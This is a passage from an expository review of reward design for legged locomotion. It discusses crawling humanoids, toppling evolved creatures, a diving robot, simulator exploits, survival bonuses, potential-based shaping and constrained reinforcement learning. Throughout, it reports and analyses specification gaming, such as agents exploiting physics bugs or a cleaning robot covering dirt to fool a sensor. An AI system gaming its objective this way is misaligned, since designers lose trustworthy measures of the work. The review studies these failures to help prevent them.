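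Wider exploration cannot fix a reward under which crawling scores best. The novelty methods that Conti and colleagues tested still return the policy that earned the most reward during training. With the effort weight of 0.005, such a search might find a good run and still return the crawl. It might also find unwanted gaits that a narrower search would have missed, such as the hip-propelled humanoid gait that Dharna and colleagues describe. Quality-diversity algorithms, which look for varied behaviours that each score well, could give the designer a collection that includes a run. The designer would then have to pick out the run by eye, because the crawl would still earn the most reward.

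## Recorded cases of bodies that slide, dive and topple

The closest recorded match to the crawling example came from PPGA, a quality-diversity algorithm. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on several simulated bodies, including a humanoid with 17 motors. PPGA sorts gaits on a grid by how much of an episode each foot spends touching the ground, and searches for a high-scoring policy for each cell. The score rewards forward progress and stability, and penalizes energy use.

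PPGA searches from one policy at a time. It estimates separately how to change the network's weights to raise the score, to increase the left foot's contact with the ground, and to increase the right foot's. It then mixes these changes in random proportions to make a batch of new policies, runs them all, and stores those that improve the grid. It uses the most useful mixtures to decide how to train the current policy next. A mixture can include a contact change with its sign reversed, which trains the policy to keep that foot off the ground.

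On the standard task, PPGA filled nearly 99 per cent of a 100-cell grid, and its best policy scored 9,677. One of its fast gaits was a jump in which the left foot touched the ground 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that PPGA builds on, scored 9,651 but filled almost none of the grid. PPGA's much wider search raised the best score by only 0.3 per cent, which suggests that ordinary training was not stuck at a poor local optimum on this task.

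The team later told Dharna and colleagues that the hip-propelled gait appeared when they removed the fall rule, which set a minimum height for the torso, to see what PPGA would find. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground for a whole episode, but the humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips with its upper body and arms raised.

The case shows that training can find a way for a humanoid to travel along the ground once a fall no longer ends the episode, but not that a plain distance reward would select that gait. PPGA searched for a gait in every cell, including the one for no foot contact, and some of its training may have favoured lifted feet directly. The hip gait only had to outscore other gaits with the same pattern of contact, and a run would have gone into a different cell. Dharna and colleagues give no speed or score for the hip gait, so it is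 unclear from their account whether it would beat a run.

### A six-legged robot that walked upside down

An earlier experiment produced a similar result with a very different body. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage. They first built a large collection of gaits in simulation, so that a robot with a broken leg could look for one that hardly used that leg. The real robot could then find a workable gait in less than two minutes.

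The collection was built with MAP-Elites, a simpler quality-diversity algorithm. It picks a stored controller, changes it at random, runs it in the simulator and measures how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Each combination of leg contact levels has its own cell in a grid, and the algorithm stores the new controller if its cell is empty or holds a slower gait. With five levels of contact for each of six legs, the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million repetitions, the algorithm had filled about 13,000 of them.

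*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms, describes a team that used MAP-Elites to find different ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk. The team thought no gait could fill the cell for walking with all six feet off the ground, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. Foot contact before the flip didn't count because the measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second.

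The search kept the fastest gait it found in each cell, so the elbow gait was only the fastest it found that didn't use the feet. As with the humanoid, the search targeted gaits without foot contact. The two cases show that such gaits exist for quite different bodies, but they provide little evidence of what a reward for speed alone would produce.

### Towers that fell over and jumpers that did not jump

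The best-known case of a speed score producing the wrong motion dates from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved the bodies and control networks of virtual creatures made of connected blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

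A human-sized figure gains only about a metre by toppling, but evolution could make these bodies taller. A rigid tower that tips over about its base moves its centre of mass forward by half its height. A 6-metre tower therefore covers 3 metres, or 0.3 metres per second averaged over the ten seconds, without any coordinated movement. A slightly taller tower scores slightly more, so evolution can improve the score by lengthening a block. A leg is harder to evolve because it adds little to the score until its joints move in a useful rhythm.

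Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so energy stored in its starting pose no longer counted. The same change would remove the metre a humanoid gains by falling forward, but it would not prevent crawling, which continues to earn reward after the fall. A settling period can even help an unwanted gait qualify, as happened when the six-legged robot flipped over without being measured.

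Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, also let training change the body, but under rules that prevented it from scoring by toppling. A two-dimensional, two-legged walker had to cross gentle terrain without falling over, and the length and width of each leg part could change by at most 75 per cent. The walker learned to hop, using its legs as a pair of springs, and scored 359, compared with 347 for the original body.

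Peter Krcah's experiments, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, show that rewarding height doesn't always produce jumping. Krcah evolved block creatures and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally, evolution produced a tall tower that scored well without moving because its centre of gravity was already high.

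Krcah then scored each creature by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. This excluded motionless towers, but some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. Each kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air.

Both scores measured the height of a point that usually rises in a jump but can be high without one. In a real jump, the whole body leaves the ground. Scoring the height of whichever body part is lowest at each moment would have given the motionless tower nothing and the falling pole little, because some part of each stays near the ground.

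### A real robot that dived

Diving has also occurred outside simulation, in the real four-legged robot that Smith and colleagues trained, a Unitree A1. Its reward at first measured forward speed relative to its own body, so a dive counted as progress. If the body tilts nose-down by an angle θ while moving horizontally at speed u and downward at speed w, its measured forward speed is

v = u cos θ + w sin θ

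A robot that tilts 30 degrees and drops at 1 metre per second has a measured forward speed of 0.5 metres per second, even if it makes no progress along the ground.

Judging by the published reward rules, the dive was probably a poor strategy even with the faulty measurement. The robot chooses an action 20 times a second. Each step earns at most 1, when forward speed is between the target and twice the target, and standing still earns 0.5. An episode ends when the robot tilts more than 30 degrees. A half-second dive could earn at most 10, while standing still for ten seconds would earn 100 and walking at the target speed for the same time would earn about 200. If the early experiments used the same rules, the faulty measurement made diving attractive early in training but did not make it the best-scoring behaviour.

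Once the researchers measured speed along the ground instead, the robot learned to walk in all four training runs on flat, solid ground, in about 20 minutes each. It also learned on a foam mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. Restricting how far its joints could move from their default angles also contributed to this success. Without that restriction, the robot made no progress in simulation.

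### Gaits that depend on a fault in the simulator

Unlike the falling towers and the diving robot, some bodies moved in ways that only a faulty simulator allows. Lehman and colleagues describe soft-bodied robots, evolved by Nick Cheney and others, that vibrated and drifted swiftly across the floor. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have so few cells, and therefore such long time steps, that their lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robots energy they had not generated. The researchers fixed this by setting a minimum body size, adding damping at the ground and changing how the simulator calculated its time step.

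Sims had a similar problem with jumping. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. A more precise score for jumping would not have helped, because the creature did leave the ground by any reasonable measure.

A designer can check for this kind of fault by rerunning the finished policy with a shorter time step or in a different simulator. If the gait stops working, it probably relied on an error. A humanoid that slides on its hips might pass, since nothing in Batra's account suggests that the motion is physically impossible. The result could still depend on how slippery the simulated floor is.

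### Which fault caused each case

| Body | What the score measured | Expected motion | Observed motion | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Progress, stability and energy use, for each pattern of foot contact | No gait without foot contact | Slides on its hips | Missing fall rule |
| Six-legged robot | Speed, for each pattern of foot contact | No gait without foot contact | Walks upside down on its elbows | No fault, since the gait met the request |
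| Sims's block creatures | Average ground speed | Limbs or snake-like movement | Tall bodies fall over | Specification failure |
| Krcah's block creatures | Height of the centre of gravity, then of the block that started lowest | Jumping | Stand tall, then tip over | Specification failure |
| Real four-legged robot | Forward speed relative to its own body | Walking | Dives onto its head | Faulty measurement, probably with a search failure |
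| Soft-bodied robots | Movement across the floor | Realistic movement | Vibrate and drift | Environment loophole |

The evidence is strongest for Krcah's creatures, because the falling poles outscored genuine jumpers by a wide margin. Lehman and colleagues give no scores for Sims's towers. Falling would have outscored any walk if the bodies could grow tall enough. If their height was limited, a good walker might have scored more, and evolution may have produced towers because they were easier to find.

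Researchers also disagree about how to label such cases. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow-walking robot as an unexpected but valid solution. Dharna and colleagues compare the hip-propelled humanoid to that robot, yet list the humanoid among agents that exploited weaknesses in their environment. They also refer to bugs in the physics engine, although the account of the humanoid doesn't describe one.

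Labeling these cases is difficult partly because the label can depend on how the designer fixes the problem. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge this in a case from the video game StarCraft II. Agents left the area where they controlled their troops, and the game's own software took over and fought well. The researchers changed the environment's boundary, so the case counts as an environmental weakness. Dharna and colleagues explain that it would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had instead added a penalty for leaving. Similarly, a designer could stop the hip gait by restoring the fall rule, which changes the environment, or by rewarding an upright torso, which changes the reward.

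A clear search failure is harder to find in these collections. Outside them, the 2018 paper *Learning to Run challenge solutions* describes a possible one. Agents trained for a running competition at first hopped like kangaroos, moving both legs together. The researchers suspected poor exploration, so they used frameskip, which holds each chosen action for several simulator steps. With a frameskip of four, the agents learned a slow but steady two-legged walk. The gait changed while the reward stayed the same, which supports the researchers' suspicion. The evidence isn't conclusive, because holding each action also changes which movements a policy can produce.

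### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Most of these cases are reliable evidence that the behaviour occurred. Lehman and colleagues collected first-hand accounts and made the contributors co-authors, and Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers directly. Several accounts describe a mechanism that readers can check, such as the tilt of the diving robot. But neither collection can show how often such behaviour occurs.

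Both collections selected stories for surprise. Lehman and colleagues wrote to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI had surprised its creators, especially ones that could seem unsafe, and approached some researchers who had already told them such stories. A researcher whose humanoid learned to walk normally would have had no reason to respond. Neither collection gives the number of ordinary training runs, so readers cannot calculate how often such surprises occur.

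Selection can also make these cases look rarer than they are. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, so many cases are never published. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the collections suggest.

The stories are also a biased sample of the causes. Collections of surprises will tend to include specification failures and simulator faults and leave out search failures, because an agent that exploits a loophole makes a better story than one stuck at a slow shuffle. This may be so even if search failures are more common in practice, as Irpan's experience suggests. A designer who has read only the collections may therefore blame the reward too quickly when a figure crawls.

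The same cases also recur across collections. The six-legged robot appears in the original experiment, Lehman and colleagues' collection, and Dharna and colleagues' discussion, all of which Jeff Clune co-wrote. Joel Lehman worked on both collections, and Victoria Krakovna, who compiled the best-known catalogue of specification gaming, co-wrote the later one. This overlap doesn't make the stories less accurate, but the three accounts of the robot describe a single case.

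In the examples Dharna and colleagues give, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning have both produced unwanted ways of moving, in several simulators and on at least one real robot, so the problem isn't limited to one algorithm or one badly written program. Their claim that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents goes further than this evidence allows.

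A researcher could measure how often a distance reward leads to crawling by training the same humanoid many times, with no fall rule and no reward except distance, and recording its torso height, foot contact and speed. Batra and colleagues averaged their main results over four training runs, which is enough to compare algorithms that differ greatly but not to estimate how often a gait appears. If none of four runs produced a crawl, the true rate could still be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 50 runs and no crawls, that upper limit would fall to about 6 per cent. If crawls did appear, Ng's test with a competent runner would show which fault had produced them.

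## Fall rules, survival bonuses and other added reward terms

Most designers who reward distance also add terms or rules to keep the figure upright. They can end the episode when the figure falls, give it a bonus for every time step it stays up, or penalize unwanted postures and movements. The standard *Humanoid* benchmark combines several of these measures, and the designer in the crawling example removed them all.

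### The Humanoid reward, term by term

The Farama Foundation's current version, Humanoid-v5, adds two terms to the reward at each step and subtracts two others.

| Term | Default value per step |
|---|---|
| Survival bonus | +5 while the torso is between 1.0 and 2.0 metres high |
| Forward reward | +1.25 × forward velocity of the centre of mass |
| Control cost | −0.1 × the sum of the squared actions |
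| Contact cost | −0.0000005 × the sum of the squared contact forces, capped at 10 |

A fall rule also ends the episode as soon as the torso's height leaves the permitted range. The figure starts with its torso at 1.4 metres. If it crawled on its hands and knees, its torso would be about an arm's length above the floor, which would end the episode.

Before control and contact costs, a humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns 5,000, and one that runs at 3 metres per second earns 8,750. One that drops to the floor to crawl earns a few hundred, mostly from the bonus during the second or so it takes to fall. If the designer switched off the fall rule but kept the bonus, a crawl at 0.8 metres per second would earn only about 1,000, because the bonus stops when the torso is too low. The height limit therefore excludes crawling by ending the episode, and would make it unattractive even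 if the episode continued. The control and contact costs have neither effect. Without the limit, a humanoid can travel along the floor for a whole episode, as the hip-sliding gait showed.

The rule restricts only height, so a figure can shuffle, hop or walk in a deep crouch without breaking it. The upper limit could hinder a designer who wants the figure to jump, because the episode ends if the torso rises more than 0.6 metres above its starting height. The limits also have to fit the body. In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation sets them at 0.275 and 0.5 metres for OP3, a small humanoid robot that would break the default rule on its first step.

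The survival bonus is large compared with the forward reward, which reaches 5 per step only at 4 metres per second, so it affects how much risk is worth taking. Without discounting, a figure that runs at 3 metres per second with a constant risk of falling earns more than one that stands still only if it falls less than about once every 12 seconds on average. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the limit is about one fall every two seconds. Early in training, a figure falls more often than that, so standing still earns more until its running improves.

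An episode can also end because time runs out, and the learning algorithm should treat this differently from a fall. A fallen figure can earn no more reward, but a good runner could have kept earning it after the time limit, so an algorithm that counts its future reward as zero underrates it. Reda and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. This improved results significantly, especially for Ant and Half Cheetah, which reached the time limit more often.

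### How large a survival bonus should be

Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D, a flat two-legged body in the PyBullet simulator, with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each. They then tested every policy without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot and never took a step.

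Without a survival bonus, an agent tends to fall forward. An agent that can't yet walk has little future reward to lose by falling, and the fall itself moves it forward. A survival bonus rewards the agent for staying upright before it can walk, so it has more time to discover how to step.

At 5, the bonus has the opposite effect. Early in training, an agent that stands still collects nearly all the reward it can earn at that stage, and a clumsy step puts that reward at risk. Reda and colleagues describe both outcomes as local optima, which makes them failures of search. Walking without falling would still score higher than standing, because it earns the same bonus plus a reward for moving. The experiment covers one simple body and one learning algorithm, so the best value, 1, may not carry over to a humanoid.

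### Rewarding a means as an end

The designer wants the figure to stay up mainly because a fallen figure can't run. The survival bonus rewards this means to an end as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses this kind of mistake with a three-state example.

The agent starts in an ordinary state, which earns nothing and is hard to leave. To reach its goal, which earns a large reward, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal earns 20 and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the ordinary state. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

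Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of a cost of 1. An agent that completes the cycle now earns about 0.21 per step, but one that stops in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the best policy is to stay there forever. This policy loses 1 per step under the designer's original reward, which is the worst possible result.

According to Marklund and colleagues, this mistake is dangerous when the agent cannot return often to the truly valuable states and can remain in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. In their example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because being close to success earned a high reward.

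The conditions help explain Reda's result, although Marklund and colleagues don't discuss walking figures. A walker can stand indefinitely. Running is the more valuable state, but a beginner can't keep it up because it soon falls, which ends the episode. A skilled runner can keep running, so the bonus no longer favours standing over running.

Standing still can also be the best policy for a skilled runner if the reward penalizes effort. With the effort weight of 0.005 used earlier, the hypothetical figure receives 0.3 per second for crawling and −1.0 for running. Suppose the designer adds a bonus for each second the figure is upright, and standing takes no power.

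| Bonus per second upright | Crawling | Running | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A bonus above 1.3 makes running score higher than crawling, but standing still scores 1.0 more than running whatever the bonus, so the agent does best by not moving. To make running the best option, the designer would have to lower the effort weight or reward speed more.

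### Posture, symmetry and effort terms

A survival bonus treats all upright postures alike, so designers often add terms that specify the movement in more detail. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. Matching the commanded velocity earned up to 10 per step. The reward also had small penalties for torque and jerky commands, a larger one for joints near their limits, and a penalty of 100 for events such as tipping more than about 44 degrees. One version added up to 5 for an upright torso, up to 2 for keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres, and a joint term with a weight of 1.

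The rule on tipping already excludes crawling, and the upright term would also count strongly against it. The joint term encourages symmetry by comparing the left and right hips at the same moment, but in a run one thigh swings forward while the other swings back. With the thighs 60 degrees apart, the part of the term that compares them falls from 1 to about 0.11. A figure that hops with both legs together would keep the full amount. The velocity reward is much larger, and the robot learned to run at about 3.5 metres per second, but if the joint term had a heavier weight, it could favour hopping over running.

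Choosing the weights is difficult because the terms have different units. A designer has to decide how many squared newton-metres of torque should offset one metre per second of speed, and the answer depends on the robot. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses a torque weight of 0.0002 for three four-legged Unitree robots, but 0.00000015 for the knees and ankles of Unitree's G1 humanoid. The first weight is about 1,300 times the second. Because the formula squares the torque, the penalties would be equal only if the humanoid's torques were about 37 times as large. The humanoid's size is unlikely to make its torques that much larger, so effort probably counts for much less in its reward.

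*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that Schumacher and colleagues designed to produce a natural human gait. It consists of a velocity term minus penalties for effort and "pain", and they chose its four weights by searching extensively for the most humanlike result. A related method adjusts the effort weight during training, because a penalty large enough to make a finished gait efficient can stop the agent from learning to walk at all. The Farama Foundation similarly recommends starting with a control cost of 0 and raising it as needed.

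### Rewards that are flat where they should be steep

Even a term that rewards exactly what the designer wants can fail because of its shape. Bora's humanoid received a commanded velocity and a reward for matching it:

reward = e^(−(c − v)² / σ²)

Here c is the commanded velocity, v is the actual velocity, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The reward is 1 when v equals c. With σ at 0.5 metres per second, a humanoid commanded to stand still loses only 15 per cent of the reward if it drifts at 0.2 metres per second. Bora's humanoid crept forward whenever the command was zero.

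The cause is that the curve is flat at its peak. Close to a speed of zero, the loss is about v²/σ², so halving the speed cuts the loss to a quarter. Suppose drifting also brings some small benefit, for example because stepping slightly forward makes balancing easier, and suppose the benefit is proportional to speed. With σ at 0.5 and a benefit of 0.4 per metre per second, the total near zero is roughly

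1 − 4v² + 0.4v

This is highest at 0.05 metres per second. A smaller benefit would give a slower drift, but the best speed would still be above zero, because near zero the benefit grows faster with speed than the loss does.

Bora fixed this by subtracting a penalty proportional to the speed itself, λ|v|, whenever the command was zero. This penalty starts to rise as soon as the agent moves, so standing still becomes a local optimum if λ is larger than the benefit per unit of speed. A λ of 1.5 is enough to outweigh the example's 0.4. In Bora's simulation, the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

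The same curve is also flat far from the target, which makes faster gaits hard to find. If the command is 3 metres per second and the figure crawls at 0.8, the reward is about four billionths, and crawling slightly faster adds almost nothing. A plain distance reward, by contrast, rises steadily with speed. One remedy is to start with slow commands and raise them as the agent improves. Bora used such a schedule to reach commands of up to 2 metres per second.

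### Parts of the body that the reward ignores

Bora's humanoid shows what happens when a reward has no term for some part of the movement. Once the waist penalty was gone, the humanoid twisted its waist to the limit. Only 2.8 per cent of its episodes ended in a fall, compared with 5.3 per cent for the corrected policy, so a designer who looked only at fall rates would have preferred the policy with the twisted waist. The fall rates are comparable, but the average rewards are not, because the two policies had different reward formulas.

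Bora explains that even when the reward has no term for a joint's angle, the angle still slightly affects the other terms, for instance by making balance easier. If a larger angle always helps slightly, the joint moves until it reaches its mechanical stop. A penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q is the angle and q₀ the preferred one, grows steeper as the joint moves away from q₀. The joint then settles where the extra penalty from moving further equals the extra benefit.

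Bora's final version rewarded the policy for matching a target waist angle between −0.7 and 0.7 radians, with the target set to zero half the time. This let the waist turn when someone wanted it to, whereas a plain penalty would have discouraged turning. These results come from one training run in simulation, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often.

The same argument applies to crawling. A distance reward doesn't include torso height, and early in training a lower torso is usually steadier. Here the floor is the mechanical stop. Bora recommends that the reward include every joint the policy controls, but that would not be enough here, because torso height depends on many joints together. A designer could give each joint a sensible target range and still get a crawl.

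### Guidance that does not change the best policy

Adding reward terms to guide learning is called reward shaping, and the survival bonus shows that it can change which behaviour the agent learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer first chooses a potential, Φ (phi), which is any function that assigns a number to each state of the body and its surroundings. When the figure moves from state s to state s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

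F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this addition exactly when it is optimal without it. Bahrpeyma (2026) adds in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no essentially different form of shaping reward based on single steps can guarantee this in every environment.

The proof is another telescoping sum. Over n steps, the discounted additions come to

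(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel. In a task that never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the first term on the right vanishes as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer can remove that term by giving every final state a potential of zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank.

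Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the difference with a cyclist who loses 1 per move and earns 100 at a goal to the right. If the designer adds 3 for each move to the right, a move right followed by a move left earns 2 and then −1. The cyclist gains 1 from each pair of moves and does best by going back and forth forever. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each state to the right, moving left takes away the 3 that moving right added, so the pair of moves loses 2, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm had run into the problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

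For the crawling figure, a designer might set the potential to ten times the height of the torso in metres. Suppose the torso is at 0.4 metres in a crawl and 1.4 metres when upright and, for simplicity, that the figure can get up in one step. With γ at 0.99, getting up adds 0.99 × 14 − 4 = 9.86 to the reward for that step, so the agent is rewarded for getting up even before it has learned to run. After that, the added reward is −0.14 per step for staying upright, compared with −0.04 for staying down. If the episode never ends, the discounted total of the added rewards is −4 whether the figure gets up or stays down.

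Potential-based shaping can therefore help with a search failure but cannot correct a specification failure. If running scores higher than crawling, an early reward for getting up may help the agent discover running. With the effort weight of 0.005, crawling scores higher than running, and shaping by any potential preserves that ranking. The designer would have to change the reward in a way that alters it.

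Without discounting, a distance reward has the same form as F, with position as the potential. The return is therefore the final position minus the starting position. The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, but here the final position keeps its value, so the reward still affects behaviour.

Fall rules make the condition on final states important. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that shaping can change the best policy when episodes end in states with arbitrary potentials. If a fallen figure kept the potential of its last position, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) would be larger the sooner it fell. A designer who uses torso height as a potential could then accidentally reward early falls.

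### Whether potential-based shaping helps in practice

The theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping reward or uses the potential to set its starting estimates of how good each action is. This equivalence holds for certain simple algorithms, but it clarifies that shaping works by giving the agent a better first guess. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much shaping helps also depends on the agent's initial estimates and the size of the ordinary rewards, so a sensible potential can still guide exploration poorly.

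Jeon and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on their running humanoid. They trained the robot ten times each with no shaping, with posture terms added directly to the reward, and with the same terms used as potentials. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. Its main advantage was that it was easier to tune, because the results depended much less on the weights given to the terms.

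They had to modify the formula to get this result. With the normal discount factor, training became unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term and kept it at 0.99 elsewhere. As they acknowledge, this gives up the guarantee. The size of the change is easy to work out, because

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The expression in square brackets is the original, harmless shaping. The rest is an ordinary posture reward at 1 per cent of its direct strength, which can change the best policy only when the competing behaviours score almost equally.

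### Penalties and constraints

A penalty sets a price on unwanted behaviour, and the agent will accept the price if the behaviour earns enough. If *Humanoid* had no height rule or survival bonus and charged 2 per step for a low torso, a fast roll at 3 metres per second would still earn 1.75 per step. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit instead:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

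The cost might be the number of steps with the torso below one metre, and d the maximum number the designer will allow. Many algorithms enforce this limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward and raising λ whenever the cost exceeds d. The designer can therefore set the limit in an easily understood unit, such as steps, while the algorithm finds the weight λ.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies both approaches in a setting small enough to count every violation. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can pick up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt improves the reading as much as picking it up does. The true measure counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

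An agent trained on the sensor's readings covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward for each cell the agent covered, and another 2 if the episode ended while it was still carrying dirt. The new agent covered no cells and delivered two of the four units, and its final sensor reading was the same as before.

| | Sensor reward only | With penalty and demonstrations |
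|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Units of dirt delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total violations | 2 | 1 |

The penalty deters covering because the agent gains 1 from the sensor for each cell it covers but loses 2. It has to exceed 1 for covering to reduce the total reward. The agent covered nothing, so the one remaining violation must be a unit that it picked up and never delivered. Discounting may explain this, because the penalty for undelivered dirt comes only at the end of the 40-step episode. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 counts for less than 1 if it is at least 14 steps away.

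The penalty may not fully explain the deliveries. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's performance fell back towards that of the agent without the penalty. Osei used only one layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fix would work on another.

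Osei proves a stronger result for a hard limit. In this environment, every unit of dirt that improves the sensor's reading ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot's possession, so

improvement in the sensor's reading = units delivered + violations

If the software stops the agent after K violations, the number of units delivered can't fall more than K below the improvement in the reading. This holds in every episode, not just on average. But Osei did not train an agent with the hard limit, and the equation holds only if the list of violations covers every way to fool the sensor.

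There is no such complete list for a running figure. *Humanoid*'s height rule is a hard limit in that a figure whose torso is too low gets no further steps, however fast it moves. The rule prevents a long crawl but does not prevent falls, and it has no effect on an ugly gait that keeps the torso above one metre. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning cannot guarantee that a robot will stay up, either during training or afterwards. Constraints make a known requirement easier to state, but the designer still has to think of it.

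### Designing rewards by trial and error

Designers usually choose reward terms and weights by training an agent, watching the result and changing the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then tested how well the method works.

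They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be free of hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. The researchers tested 5,196 such functions with different settings of the learning algorithm and ranked them by how many steps the agent spent without hunger.

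A reward that worked well with one training setting often failed with another. Rankings of the rewards under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This suggests that a designer who adjusts a reward until training looks good may be fitting it to the algorithm more than to the task, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

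They also gave 30 experts an hour to train the best agent they could. The experts tried about four reward functions each on average, and 53 per cent submitted one whose best policy did not solve the task in every layout. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had already tried another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Almost all the experts added guidance to the reward, although the available algorithms could learn the task without it.

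Many of the faulty rewards have the same flaw as the survival bonus. In 83 per cent of the sessions, the expert ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink forever. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty again. The ranking was reasonable but did not account for how the rewards would add up over an episode, which only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned.

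The study used one artificial task and mostly student participants, so the percentages may not apply to professional animators or roboticists. But the reward for a walking humanoid has many more than four terms to balance, and its designer usually has no exact measure of success to check them against.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the real task and one that helps the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the training reward and judge every result by the task reward, which stays fixed. Reda and colleagues did this when they trained walkers with a survival bonus and tested them without it. With a bonus of 5 per step, one walker earned a high training reward by standing still, so a designer who compared the walkers by that reward could have mistaken this one for a success.

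## Obstacles and terrain that make running and jumping pay

Designers can also keep the reward simple and change the terrain. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues trained simulated agents on obstacle courses, rewarding them mainly for moving forward. The agents learned to run, jump, crouch and turn without a separate reward for any of these movements. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a simple progress reward leads to crawling.

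The experiments used three bodies. The planar walker has two legs and six motors and cannot move sideways. The quadruped has four legs and eight motors, and the humanoid has 21 motors. Each policy received height measurements of the terrain ahead, up to 8 metres for the walker, so it could prepare for a jump. A program generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, uneven ground, walls to walk around, or platforms to jump onto or crouch under.

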